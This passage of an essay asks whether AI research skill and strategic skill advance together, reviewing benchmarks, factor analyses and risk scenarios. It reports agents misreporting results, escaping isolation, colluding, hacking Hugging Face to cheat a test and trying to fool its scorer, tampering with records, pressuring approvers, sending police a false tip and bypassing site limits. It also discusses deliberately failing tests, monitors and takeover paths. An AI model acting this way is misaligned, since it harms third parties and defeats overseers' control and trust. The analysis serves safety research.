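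The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue the equipped humans' side more fully in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They think the contest that matters is between AI that pursues long-term strategies and people aided by AI that does short, checkable jobs. They expect the people to hold their own, because they think extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. The world is chaotic, and beyond some horizon even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. If small errors in a forecast double every month, a forecaster who starts with a thousand times less error can see only about ten months further, since 2^10 is about 1,000.

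Ten months of extra foresight would still be a large advantage in a market or a war. A strategist can also do well without seeing far ahead, by noticing changes sooner and replanning faster, and benwr's list includes this skill.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. Societies evidently don't choose their leaders for intellect alone. But executives' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 at the smallest firms listed, so intellect may help somewhat. The tests also covered only the human range, so they are weak evidence about an AI trained to persuade.

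### Whether anyone could measure it

benwr concedes that the new term is as vague as the ones it replaces, and defends it as closer to the heart of the problem. An attempt at a number shows how hard it is to do better. In *Biological humans collectively exert at most 400 gigabits/s*, benwr reasons that an agent making one yes-or-no choice per second can at best halve the range of possible futures each second. High estimates put a person's information throughput at about 50 bits per second, so eight billion people could exert at most

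8 billion × 50 = 400 billion bits per second

of control over the world. Nate Soares found the flaw. Someone could press a button that starts a superintelligence devoted to that person's wishes, and so exert almost unlimited influence with a single choice.

Counting the goals an agent could reach looks more promising. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals, and accounts for what the person expects others to do and for limits on human reasoning. A similar measure for AI would need a good model of the people opposing the AI, which is the hardest part of the problem. Counting options can also overstate power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, which would not give its owner much power.

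The component skills are easier to test, though even "superhuman persuasion" needs a precise definition. *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes a hypothetical system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but subhuman at getting them to join a monastery. Results may also depend on whether people know they are talking to an AI. Prediction is simpler to test because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, but a system that forecasts accurately may not know how to use its forecasts.

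A single score for strategic ability is therefore unlikely to mean much. A usable test would compare an agent with named opponents under stated conditions, and it would need at least these features:

- expert human teams as the standard, with the best AI tools of a stated date
- equal starting resources, with repeated trials at different amounts of money and access
- live opponents who know what they face and can adapt
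- contests long enough to require coalitions and recovery from setbacks
- separate scores for prediction, persuasion and planning, so that testers can see why an agent won

Such tests would be expensive. If an agent beat the best teams 60% of the time, testers would need about 150 independent contests for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even match, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If it won 90% of the time, eight contests would be enough. Testers could therefore detect overwhelming superiority with few contests, but would struggle to detect when AI first becomes slightly better than the best teams, especially if each contest took months.

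An agent tested with real money and access could do harm, while one tested in a sealed simulation shows only part of its skill. Carlsmith also warns that more capable systems will be better at working out what behaviour people are looking for. An agent able to pass a test might see a reason to fail it on purpose, so a low score would be weaker evidence of safety than a high score would be of danger.

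## Whether research and strategic ability rise together in current systems

Nobody has yet run contests long and varied enough to measure strategic ability properly, so the evidence on it comes from simpler tests. The evidence on research ability is clearer, because people can check whether a proof or a training method works. Comparing the two sets of evidence gives a first answer to the main factual question behind the four views, which is whether an AI that gets better at research also gets better at dealing with opponents.

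### Research ability is itself uneven

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI proved that, under a smooth outside force, a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that the speed of the fluid becomes infinite.

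About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), and a computer has checked it. That is 880,000 agent-hours, about the number of hours one person works in 440 years. It is less clear how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

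On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This conjecture from the late 1970s is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers,

perm(A) = Σ a(1, σ(1)) × a(2, σ(2)) × … × a(n, σ(n)),

where the sum runs over every way σ of picking one entry from each row and each column. The better-known determinant adds up the same products but puts a minus sign in front of half of them. Those signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a 20 × 20 grid in a few thousand steps. Adding up the products for the permanent one at a time would take about 2.4 billion billion. The new proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as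 a fixed power of n.

Genewein and colleagues list other recent examples, including a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. They add that today's AI can do such work only with a lot of money and computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, self-distillation policy optimisation, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours each. Neither model had seen the human paper or had internet access.

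Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and the gain Fable 5 claimed came from random noise. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone using the agents for research would have to check all their results.

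Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't match the human paper even though they had probably seen it in training. Evidently the idea was hard both to think of and to carry out.

These results probably make AI look worse than it is. Epoch compared the agents with a method that people had published because it worked, but most human attempts at a new training method fail. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have ended up near zero. The agents almost certainly had far less computing power than OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

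But budget doesn't explain everything, because AI also does worse at research that depends on judgement. In November 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the assessment *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their performance on tasks that a program can check kept improving exponentially.

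AI companies' own experience is similar. Fortune (2026) reported that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the research work that OpenAI's staff hand over to agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that benchmark trends imply AI can do with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

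Ordinary paid work is a useful comparison because its quality also has to be judged by people. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI can therefore improve quickly at work that no program can score. But a freelance client writes the brief and wants the project to succeed, so a high score is little evidence of how AI would cope with an opponent.

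### Tests with opponents and long plans

The most elaborate recent test of AI strategy is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in a simulated crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. It could signal restraint while preparing an attack. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed this only to that model.

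Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Claude won all 6 of its games without a deadline but only 2 of the 6 with one, while GPT-5.2 lost all 4 of its games without a deadline and won 6 of the 8 with one. The sample is small, but these results suggest that a model's strategic ability can depend heavily on the situation.

Payne found that the models bluffed, reasoned about what their opponents believed and assessed their own skill at forecasting. The format encouraged some of this, since it required a forecast on every turn and separated signals from actions. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though a good human strategist sometimes would. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

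No people played in this tournament, so it doesn't measure how close the models were to human level. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models, which are now several generations old, were significantly more aggressive than the experts and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents.

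The board game Diplomacy is a better test of coalition building. Seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and can break any promise. In 2022, Meta's system Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than double the average of its human opponents. Meta built Cicero for this one game by combining a language model with a separate planning system. It is a small example of strategic skill without research ability, and evidence that developers can build the first without the second.

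General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets any language model play with full negotiation. They found that larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately. This supports the idea that strategic ability rises with general ability. Progress in negotiation has been less even. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes an earlier test on 35 negotiation tasks, in which GPT-4 did well overall but struggled with subjective judgement and adapting its strategy. Newer benchmarks such as *Cattle Trade* (2026) test bluffing, bidding and bargaining together.

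Two single-player card games test planning and learning separately. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, within six months, the best models went from struggling at *Slay the Spire*, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of attempts at its basic difficulty. In *Earthborne Rangers*, Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the same part of the game up to 30 times. It gave them the rulebook, encouraged them to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of their attempts would count. Their scores barely improved and stayed far below an expert human's 20 out of 21. An AI that can't learn from 30 attempts at a card game would probably struggle to learn from a failed political campaign. But models improved so quickly at *Slay the Spire* that this weakness may not last.

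Running a business takes the same kind of persistence. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave models $500 to run a simulated vending machine for several simulated months, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. Such failures would matter a great deal in a ten-year plan, even if the model did well on average.

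Researchers have measured persuasion more thoroughly than any other part of strategy. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the pairs that didn't tie. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger effect than making the model larger, but also tended to make it less accurate.

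In late 2025, AI was slightly worse at forecasting than the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. It projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026.

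All these tests leave out a lot of what a political or military strategist has to do.

| Test | What it captures | What real strategy would add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis | Bluffing and prediction over about 16 turns | Human opponents, advisers and allies |
| Diplomacy | Alliances and betrayal | A world without fixed rules or a fixed set of players |
| Card games | Planning under uncertainty | An opponent who adapts |
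| Vending machine | Months of steady management | Rivals who want the business to fail |
| Debates and political conversations | Changing a stranger's opinion | Getting people to act, perhaps against their own interests |
| Forecasting | Estimating what will happen | Deciding what to do about it |

Current systems seem to have many of the components of strategy at or near the level of ordinary people, and some above it. They are weaker at combining those components over a long period and at learning from what goes wrong. None of the tests compares a general-purpose model with the best human groups, so we can't tell from them how far AI is from the level that benwr worries about.

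### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

If everything AI does depended on a single ability, a model that beat another on one kind of test would usually beat it on the others. Researchers look for such patterns using factor analysis and related methods, which identify a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores.

The results support a strong common factor, but it usually leaves some of the variation unexplained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across a large set of models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language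 modelling.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham reported a second pattern in benchmark scores, beyond general capability, that separated models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at the agentic tasks. Agentic tasks such as operating a computer require some of the same persistence as outwitting opponents, though the two are not the same.

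The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the common factor into a scale. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch fits all three quantities to a large collection of scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. With α = 1, a model two units above the difficulty gets 88% and a model one unit below it gets 27%. Because every result helps to place every model, Epoch can compare models that never took the same tests.

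According to Epoch AI, the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. They also scored nearly the same on the Remote Labor Index, as a common factor would predict.

Payne's tournament is a small counterexample, because a general capability score would have been a poor guide to which model would win. Claude Sonnet 4 finished first overall in the nuclear game, GPT-5.2 second and Gemini 3 Flash third, which reverses their order on Epoch's index, where they score 142, 152 and 153. Three models are too few to establish much, and Epoch's score for GPT-5.2 is for a very high reasoning setting, which the tournament may not have used. The game may also have rewarded a willingness to escalate more than skill.

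The larger problem is that these analyses include very few tests with opponents. A common factor among mathematics, coding and general knowledge can't show that strategic ability shares that factor. Even if researchers added strategic tests and found that they correlated strongly with the others, two questions would remain.

One is whether the correlation holds among the most advanced models. Suppose that a model's research score is g + r and its strategy score is g + s, where g is general ability and r and s are separate skills that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If V is the variance of g, then

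correlation = V / (V + 1).

General ability varies widely in a sample that runs from the weakest models of 2022 to the strongest of 2026. If V = 9 for that sample, the correlation between research and strategic ability is 0.9. Among the leading models of a single year, V might be only 0.25, which lowers the correlation to 0.2. The correlation falls only because these models differ less in general ability. The single-year correlation is more useful for judging whether a lab could build a system that is excellent at research but poor at strategy, but most analyses report something closer to the correlation for the full sample.

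Suppose that research and strategic ability both improve steadily, but strategic ability reaches each human level exactly four years after research ability does. The two would be perfectly correlated across successive models despite the four-year gap. A common factor is therefore compatible with a long interval in which AI can do valuable research but can't take over. But a common factor does make it less likely that research ability could improve rapidly while strategic ability doesn't improve at all.

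Measuring the gap is harder still, because no capability scale is known to have equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Nobody knows whether the step from 140 to 145 on Epoch's index is as large as the step from 150 to 155. The spacing depends partly on the formula, since another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores about as well and give different intervals. Epoch sets the numbers by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

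The choice of tests also affects the gaps between models' scores, because people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. An apparent acceleration could be partly due to a change in the tests. Progress over the same years looks fairly linear on Epoch's index but steeply exponential on METR's chart, which measures tasks by how long they take people.

This objection has little effect on rankings. If one model beats another on nearly every test, it is probably better, whatever the units. But a claim such as "AI is improving half as fast at strategy as at research" has no clear meaning without a common unit. It makes more sense to compare the dates when AI first beats the best human mathematicians and the best human negotiators. Those dates depend on how good people are at each task. That is a drawback for a general theory of intelligence, but not for working out when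 people could lose control.

### Why AI is better at some things than others

One likely cause of this unevenness is that programs can score some kinds of answers more easily than others. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, so they need a quick and reliable way to recognise success. They can use proof checkers for mathematics and tests for code, but they have nothing comparable for choosing a research direction, because people may need years to find out whether the choice was good. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

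Epoch's research task shows that having a score isn't always enough. The agents had a clear score to improve, but each trial took a lot of computing power and the results varied by chance. By contrast, the agents described earlier that reduced faults in small language models could test an idea in about half an hour. Reliable feedback that takes little time and computing power seems to matter more than whether a score exists. Real strategy gives very poor feedback by this standard, since a ten-year campaign happens only once.

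Games give quick feedback, however, and developers can have models play each other millions of times. It is unknown whether skill at games would carry over to politics. Ability evidently doesn't always transfer well, even between kinds of office work. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that the length of tasks AI could do was similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

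The rival explanation is that AI is good at what companies choose to train it to do. Even the mathematical ability of OpenAI's models partly reflects such a choice, since the company has put automated research ahead of mathematics. AI companies have had more reason to train models to write code, which they can sell and use themselves, than to conduct long negotiations. The persuasion experiments support this explanation, because a modest amount of targeted training produced a large improvement.

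If strategic ability lags because it is hard to score, the delay could last until someone builds realistic simulations or finds a trustworthy way to judge long-term plans. If it lags because developers have given it low priority, a company could close much of the gap within a few rounds of training once it saw a profit in AI executives or negotiators. Both causes probably matter, and the strong results in persuasion suggest that low priority matters more for the simpler parts of strategy.

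Current models may also lack the ability to learn well from experience, which neither explanation covers well. People get better at a game, a job or a rivalry while they are engaged in it, but the models in *Earthborne Rangers* hardly improved even with notes from earlier attempts. Better learning from experience would help with strategy and also with experimental research, where a scientist has to remember what failed and work out why.

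### How the four views interpret the record

MIRI's supporters can point out that AI has done best where a computer can check the answer, which Yudkowsky had already treated as a special case. On their reading, AI is weak at both open-ended research and long contests because both need a general ability to plan around surprises. They would expect both weaknesses to disappear together once AI has that ability in full. The record so far fits this view well enough, but it would fit much less well if AI made a series of major discoveries in experimental science and still couldn't learn a card game.

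Ngo and Christiano expected AI to become very useful for research before it could take over, and that has happened in mathematics. But METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed, and designing tests for AI is a large part of alignment research. If AI gains the judgement that alignment requires at about the same time as strategic ability, there could be only a short time when it can do the safety research that people most need, even if it has been proving great theorems for much longer.

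The evidence is less useful for Drexler and Bengio's question of whether research can be done without goals. Agents produced both OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the attempts in Epoch's test, so neither is evidence that a system without goals could do as well. Drexler could count the Navier–Stokes run as another bounded job, since it lasted less than four days and dealt with one problem. Bengio could point to Payne's tournament, where models trained as assistants readily deceived their opponents once they had something to gain in the game.

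If benwr is right that strategic ability is the threshold to watch, researchers have been measuring the wrong things. An AI can prove a famous conjecture without gaining any influence over people. Few tests would reveal a dangerous strategist, and those that exist are small and rarely include expert human opponents. Such tests could also easily mislead. GPT-5.2 lost every one of Payne's games without a deadline, so someone who saw only those games might have concluded that it had little strategic ability.

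## Risks from a system strong in research and weak in strategy

Suppose a lab built an AI that made major discoveries in many sciences but was poor at dealing with opponents. It would pose different risks from a superintelligence strong in both research and strategy, but not necessarily smaller ones. It would be much less likely to take over by deceiving its developers for years, winning allies and outlasting every attempt to stop it. But its technical skill could still be enough to cause a catastrophe, either by helping people carry out a plan of their own or without anyone having planned it.

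*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists five separate properties that affect what an AI could do on its own: capability at tasks, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time, and strategic competence, which is much the same as strategic ability. A disaster doesn't require all five. A capable system with little autonomy can help a malicious user, and an error can do great damage even if the system isn't planning against people.

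Sienicki and Sienicki also separate severe disasters from permanent ones, by which they mean extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, or a permanent loss of human influence. Their accounting amounts to

chance of a permanent outcome = P × (1 − Q) + D,

where P is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance that humanity then avoids every permanent outcome, and D is the chance of a permanent outcome without any such catastrophe. They give no estimates. If P were 10% and Q were 95%, the first term would be 0.5%. Weak strategy should raise Q, because an accident doesn't adapt to the people who are trying to recover from it, as a hostile strategist would. It does less to lower D, which includes the chance that a small group of people gradually gains permanent control.

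### People who misuse its findings

An AI system that is strong in research might discover a more dangerous pathogen, or a flaw in software that millions of computers run, and someone could use the discovery to do harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies biological and chemical attacks as intentional, led by humans and dependent on the AI's competence rather than its failure. Making the AI more reliable therefore would not prevent such attacks, and could make it more useful to an attacker.

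When Chin wrote in September 2025, nobody had credibly claimed that AI was suggesting new routes to biological weapons. The worry was mostly that AI would make known methods easier to follow. An AI far better than human biologists could also find new ones. Safeguards are imperfect even for known dangers. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a February 2026 finding that, in tests where they operated a computer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons.

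Turning a biological design into a weapon requires getting the materials, doing skilled laboratory work and testing the result, all of which takes time and may attract attention. Automated laboratories would reduce these obstacles. Attacks on software face almost no such delay, because an attacker can copy working code at once. The main limit on these attacks is that defenders can use similar AI to find and fix the flaws first, but they may not have long. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread and sophisticated AI attacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

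The most direct defence is to control who can use the dangerous abilities. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause a catastrophe in a given year. If a million people can use an AI that makes this feasible, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. If only a thousand people can use it, the chance is about 0.1%, even if vetting doesn't select safer people.

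Developers can check customers' identities, block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and protect their models from theft. But restrictions also affect defenders. Platformer reported that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the company couldn't use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Developers who restrict access therefore need a quick way to give it to trusted defenders.

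### A successor that has strategic ability

As Bostrom's idea of indirect reach implies, a system strong in AI research could also help to build a successor with the skills it lacks. It could do this without wanting such a successor or understanding what one could do. A company might ask it to train an AI executive, or developers might adopt one of its inventions to speed up laboratory work and find that the invention improved long-range planning too. The new system would then carry out any takeover, and the old system's strategic weakness would only have delayed it.

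Sienicki and Sienicki describe several possible bottlenecks. An AI's proposal speeds up later research only if experiments confirm it, engineers can implement it and the resulting system is better at research. Shortages of hardware, data or money can also slow the cycle. People must also approve the successor's training, unless they have handed over that decision.

Developers can defend against this route by treating each successor as an unknown system, even if a harmless AI designed it. They can require human approval for every large training run and test the new model's strategic ability before giving it money, internet access or authority. Tests of long-term planning are the weak point, because a lab is unlikely to wait years for the results. The research system might also corrupt the safety work its successor depends on. Anthropic's risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model lists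 altered safety research as one way AI could raise the risk of later harm.

### Errors in systems that people rely on

Suppose an AI designs control software for electricity grids that works better than anything engineers have written, but fails under a rare combination of conditions that nobody tested. The AI's scientific skill makes this kind of error more dangerous, because a better design is used more widely and fewer people can check it. A long record of good results would also give operators less reason to look for flaws.

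Sienicki and Sienicki point out that services that share a model may share its weaknesses. Suppose ten grid operators use ten different systems, each with an independent 1% chance of serious failure this year. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If they all use the same system, and a fault in it would affect all of them at once, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but an operator can get help from neighbours that still have power.

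Society could recover from most failures of this kind. Even a long national blackout would leave survivors who know how to rebuild, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction has to establish much more than an argument for a lesser disaster. Errors therefore seem more likely to cause terrible accidents than to end civilisation, unless the product can spread by itself, as an engineered organism might.

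The defences are mostly ordinary engineering. Operators can introduce a new design in a few places first, use different systems for critical services and keep manual controls that staff practise using. Chin adds failure analysis after incidents and methods for examining how parts of a system interact, because small faults can combine into a large one even when each part seems to work. Investigators would have to check the AI's own account of what went wrong, because an AI can overstate its results without trying to outwit anyone, as the agents in Epoch AI's research test did in their write-ups.

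### A small group that supplies the strategy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by AI. Such people might lead a company, an army or a faction within a government. Even a perfectly obedient AI would give them new weapons, better surveillance or a huge economic lead, and they would choose their allies, their targets and when to act. Ordinary political skill might be enough, since their opponents would also have only ordinary skill, and worse technology.

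People who seize power usually need help from many others, including scientists, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn the public. An AI that does the science removes the need for some of these people, and the machines it designs might replace others. A group using such an AI would still have to build what it invents, which is hard to hide, and rivals might have comparable AI. The group would also get no superhuman advice on holding its own coalition together.

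Rapid progress would give everyone else less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

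MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prevent extreme concentrations of power. They suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. But wide availability also gives more potential attackers a dangerous tool. The best defence against misuse is to restrict access, which gives more power to whoever controls the AI. A partial solution is to restrict only the most dangerous abilities and have several independent bodies inspect how people with access use them. This would protect people from a company better than from their own government.

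### The Hugging Face incident

The closest thing so far to a large accident caused by technical skill happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

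Greenblatt (2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with each other and around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to get the test's answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they got them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

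Although the agents had the technical skill to compromise another company, they were wrong about the scorer. The published version of the test includes such a check, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in did nothing for their scores. A good strategist might have made the same mistake, but would probably have asked whether a test score was worth the risk of being caught.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A narrow goal, great persistence and enough access were sufficient to explain the agents' behavior, without a long-term plan against humanity.

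The agents mainly attacked software, not people. In one exchange described by Axios, an agent proposed contacting a real person, a second agent vetoed this as "social engineering", and the first obeyed. The agents may still have been able to manipulate people. In separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do so, Liu and Gold reported for CNN. Both put pressure on a human approver, and Anthropic's model used fake identities to deceive real people. Fortune (2026) added that agents running on the Anthropic model wiped evidence of what they had done.

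The Hugging Face agents also showed some organisational skill. They divided up the work, and one coordinator passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget. But they got in each other's way and were easily influenced by other agents. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Coordinating copies of a model on similar tasks is much easier than holding together a coalition of people who want different things. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI can do serious technical harm without a long-range plan, but weaker evidence that today's models lack strategic ability.

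The agents' poor strategy made them easier to catch, but only once people understood the evidence. The agents tampered with some of their records, mostly to fool the scorer, but left plenty of other evidence. An internal team noticed some of the messages in late May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, 69 days after the first known message on 12 May. None of the agents had alerted the company by then.

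OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, less internet access, tighter control over model weights, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements. The isolation measures are useful whether an agent is pursuing a better test score or control of the world, so developers can adopt them without first determining how strategic their models are. The harm in July stayed fairly small partly because the agents' goals were so limited.

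### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 describes smaller incidents. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description.

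Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This case required almost no technical skill, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and anyone can fill in a form. It illustrates how an AI can do harm because it understands people and institutions poorly. Most adults would realise that a false tip could send detectives after an innocent person. An AI that was superb at chemistry but equally careless about the world outside the laboratory could make much worse mistakes.

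Other incidents in the report did involve technical skill. Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that a site charged for. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) notes that the unintended actions happened during internal use as well as in tests. These actions served small, immediate tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether the models could carry out a long plan.

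Anthropic had studied some earlier break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic identified two recurring faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A critic quoted in Fortune objected to descriptions of AI "going rogue", and said that Anthropic's agents had only done what people told them to do. The objection to the wording is fair, and it puts some of the blame on whoever set up the test. It applies less well to the Hugging Face agents, since some of them recognised that attacking another company was outside their task and carried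 on.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For accidents like these, detecting the behaviour quickly matters more than correctly explaining the AI's motives.

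### Risks and defences across the grid

A system strong in strategy but weak in research would need nearly the opposite precautions. Controls on dangerous findings would do little to restrain it, because it would gain power mainly through people it could persuade or hire. Isolating its computers would help only as long as it couldn't persuade someone to connect them.

The best defences would limit the system's money, authority and private contact with decision-makers. Large decisions could require agreement from several people who take advice from different sources, so that deceiving one of them wouldn't be enough. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists harmful manipulation as a separate systemic risk, alongside loss of control, cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction.

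| System | Main risk | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak research, weak strategy | Misuse of known methods, and errors that many users repeat | Usage limits and human checking |
| Strong research, weak strategy | Dangerous discoveries in human hands, and a more strategic successor | Controlled access, outside inspection of whoever controls the system, and approval and testing of successors |
| Weak research, strong strategy | Manipulation that wins it money, authority and allies | Limits on its resources and authority, and decisions by several independent people |
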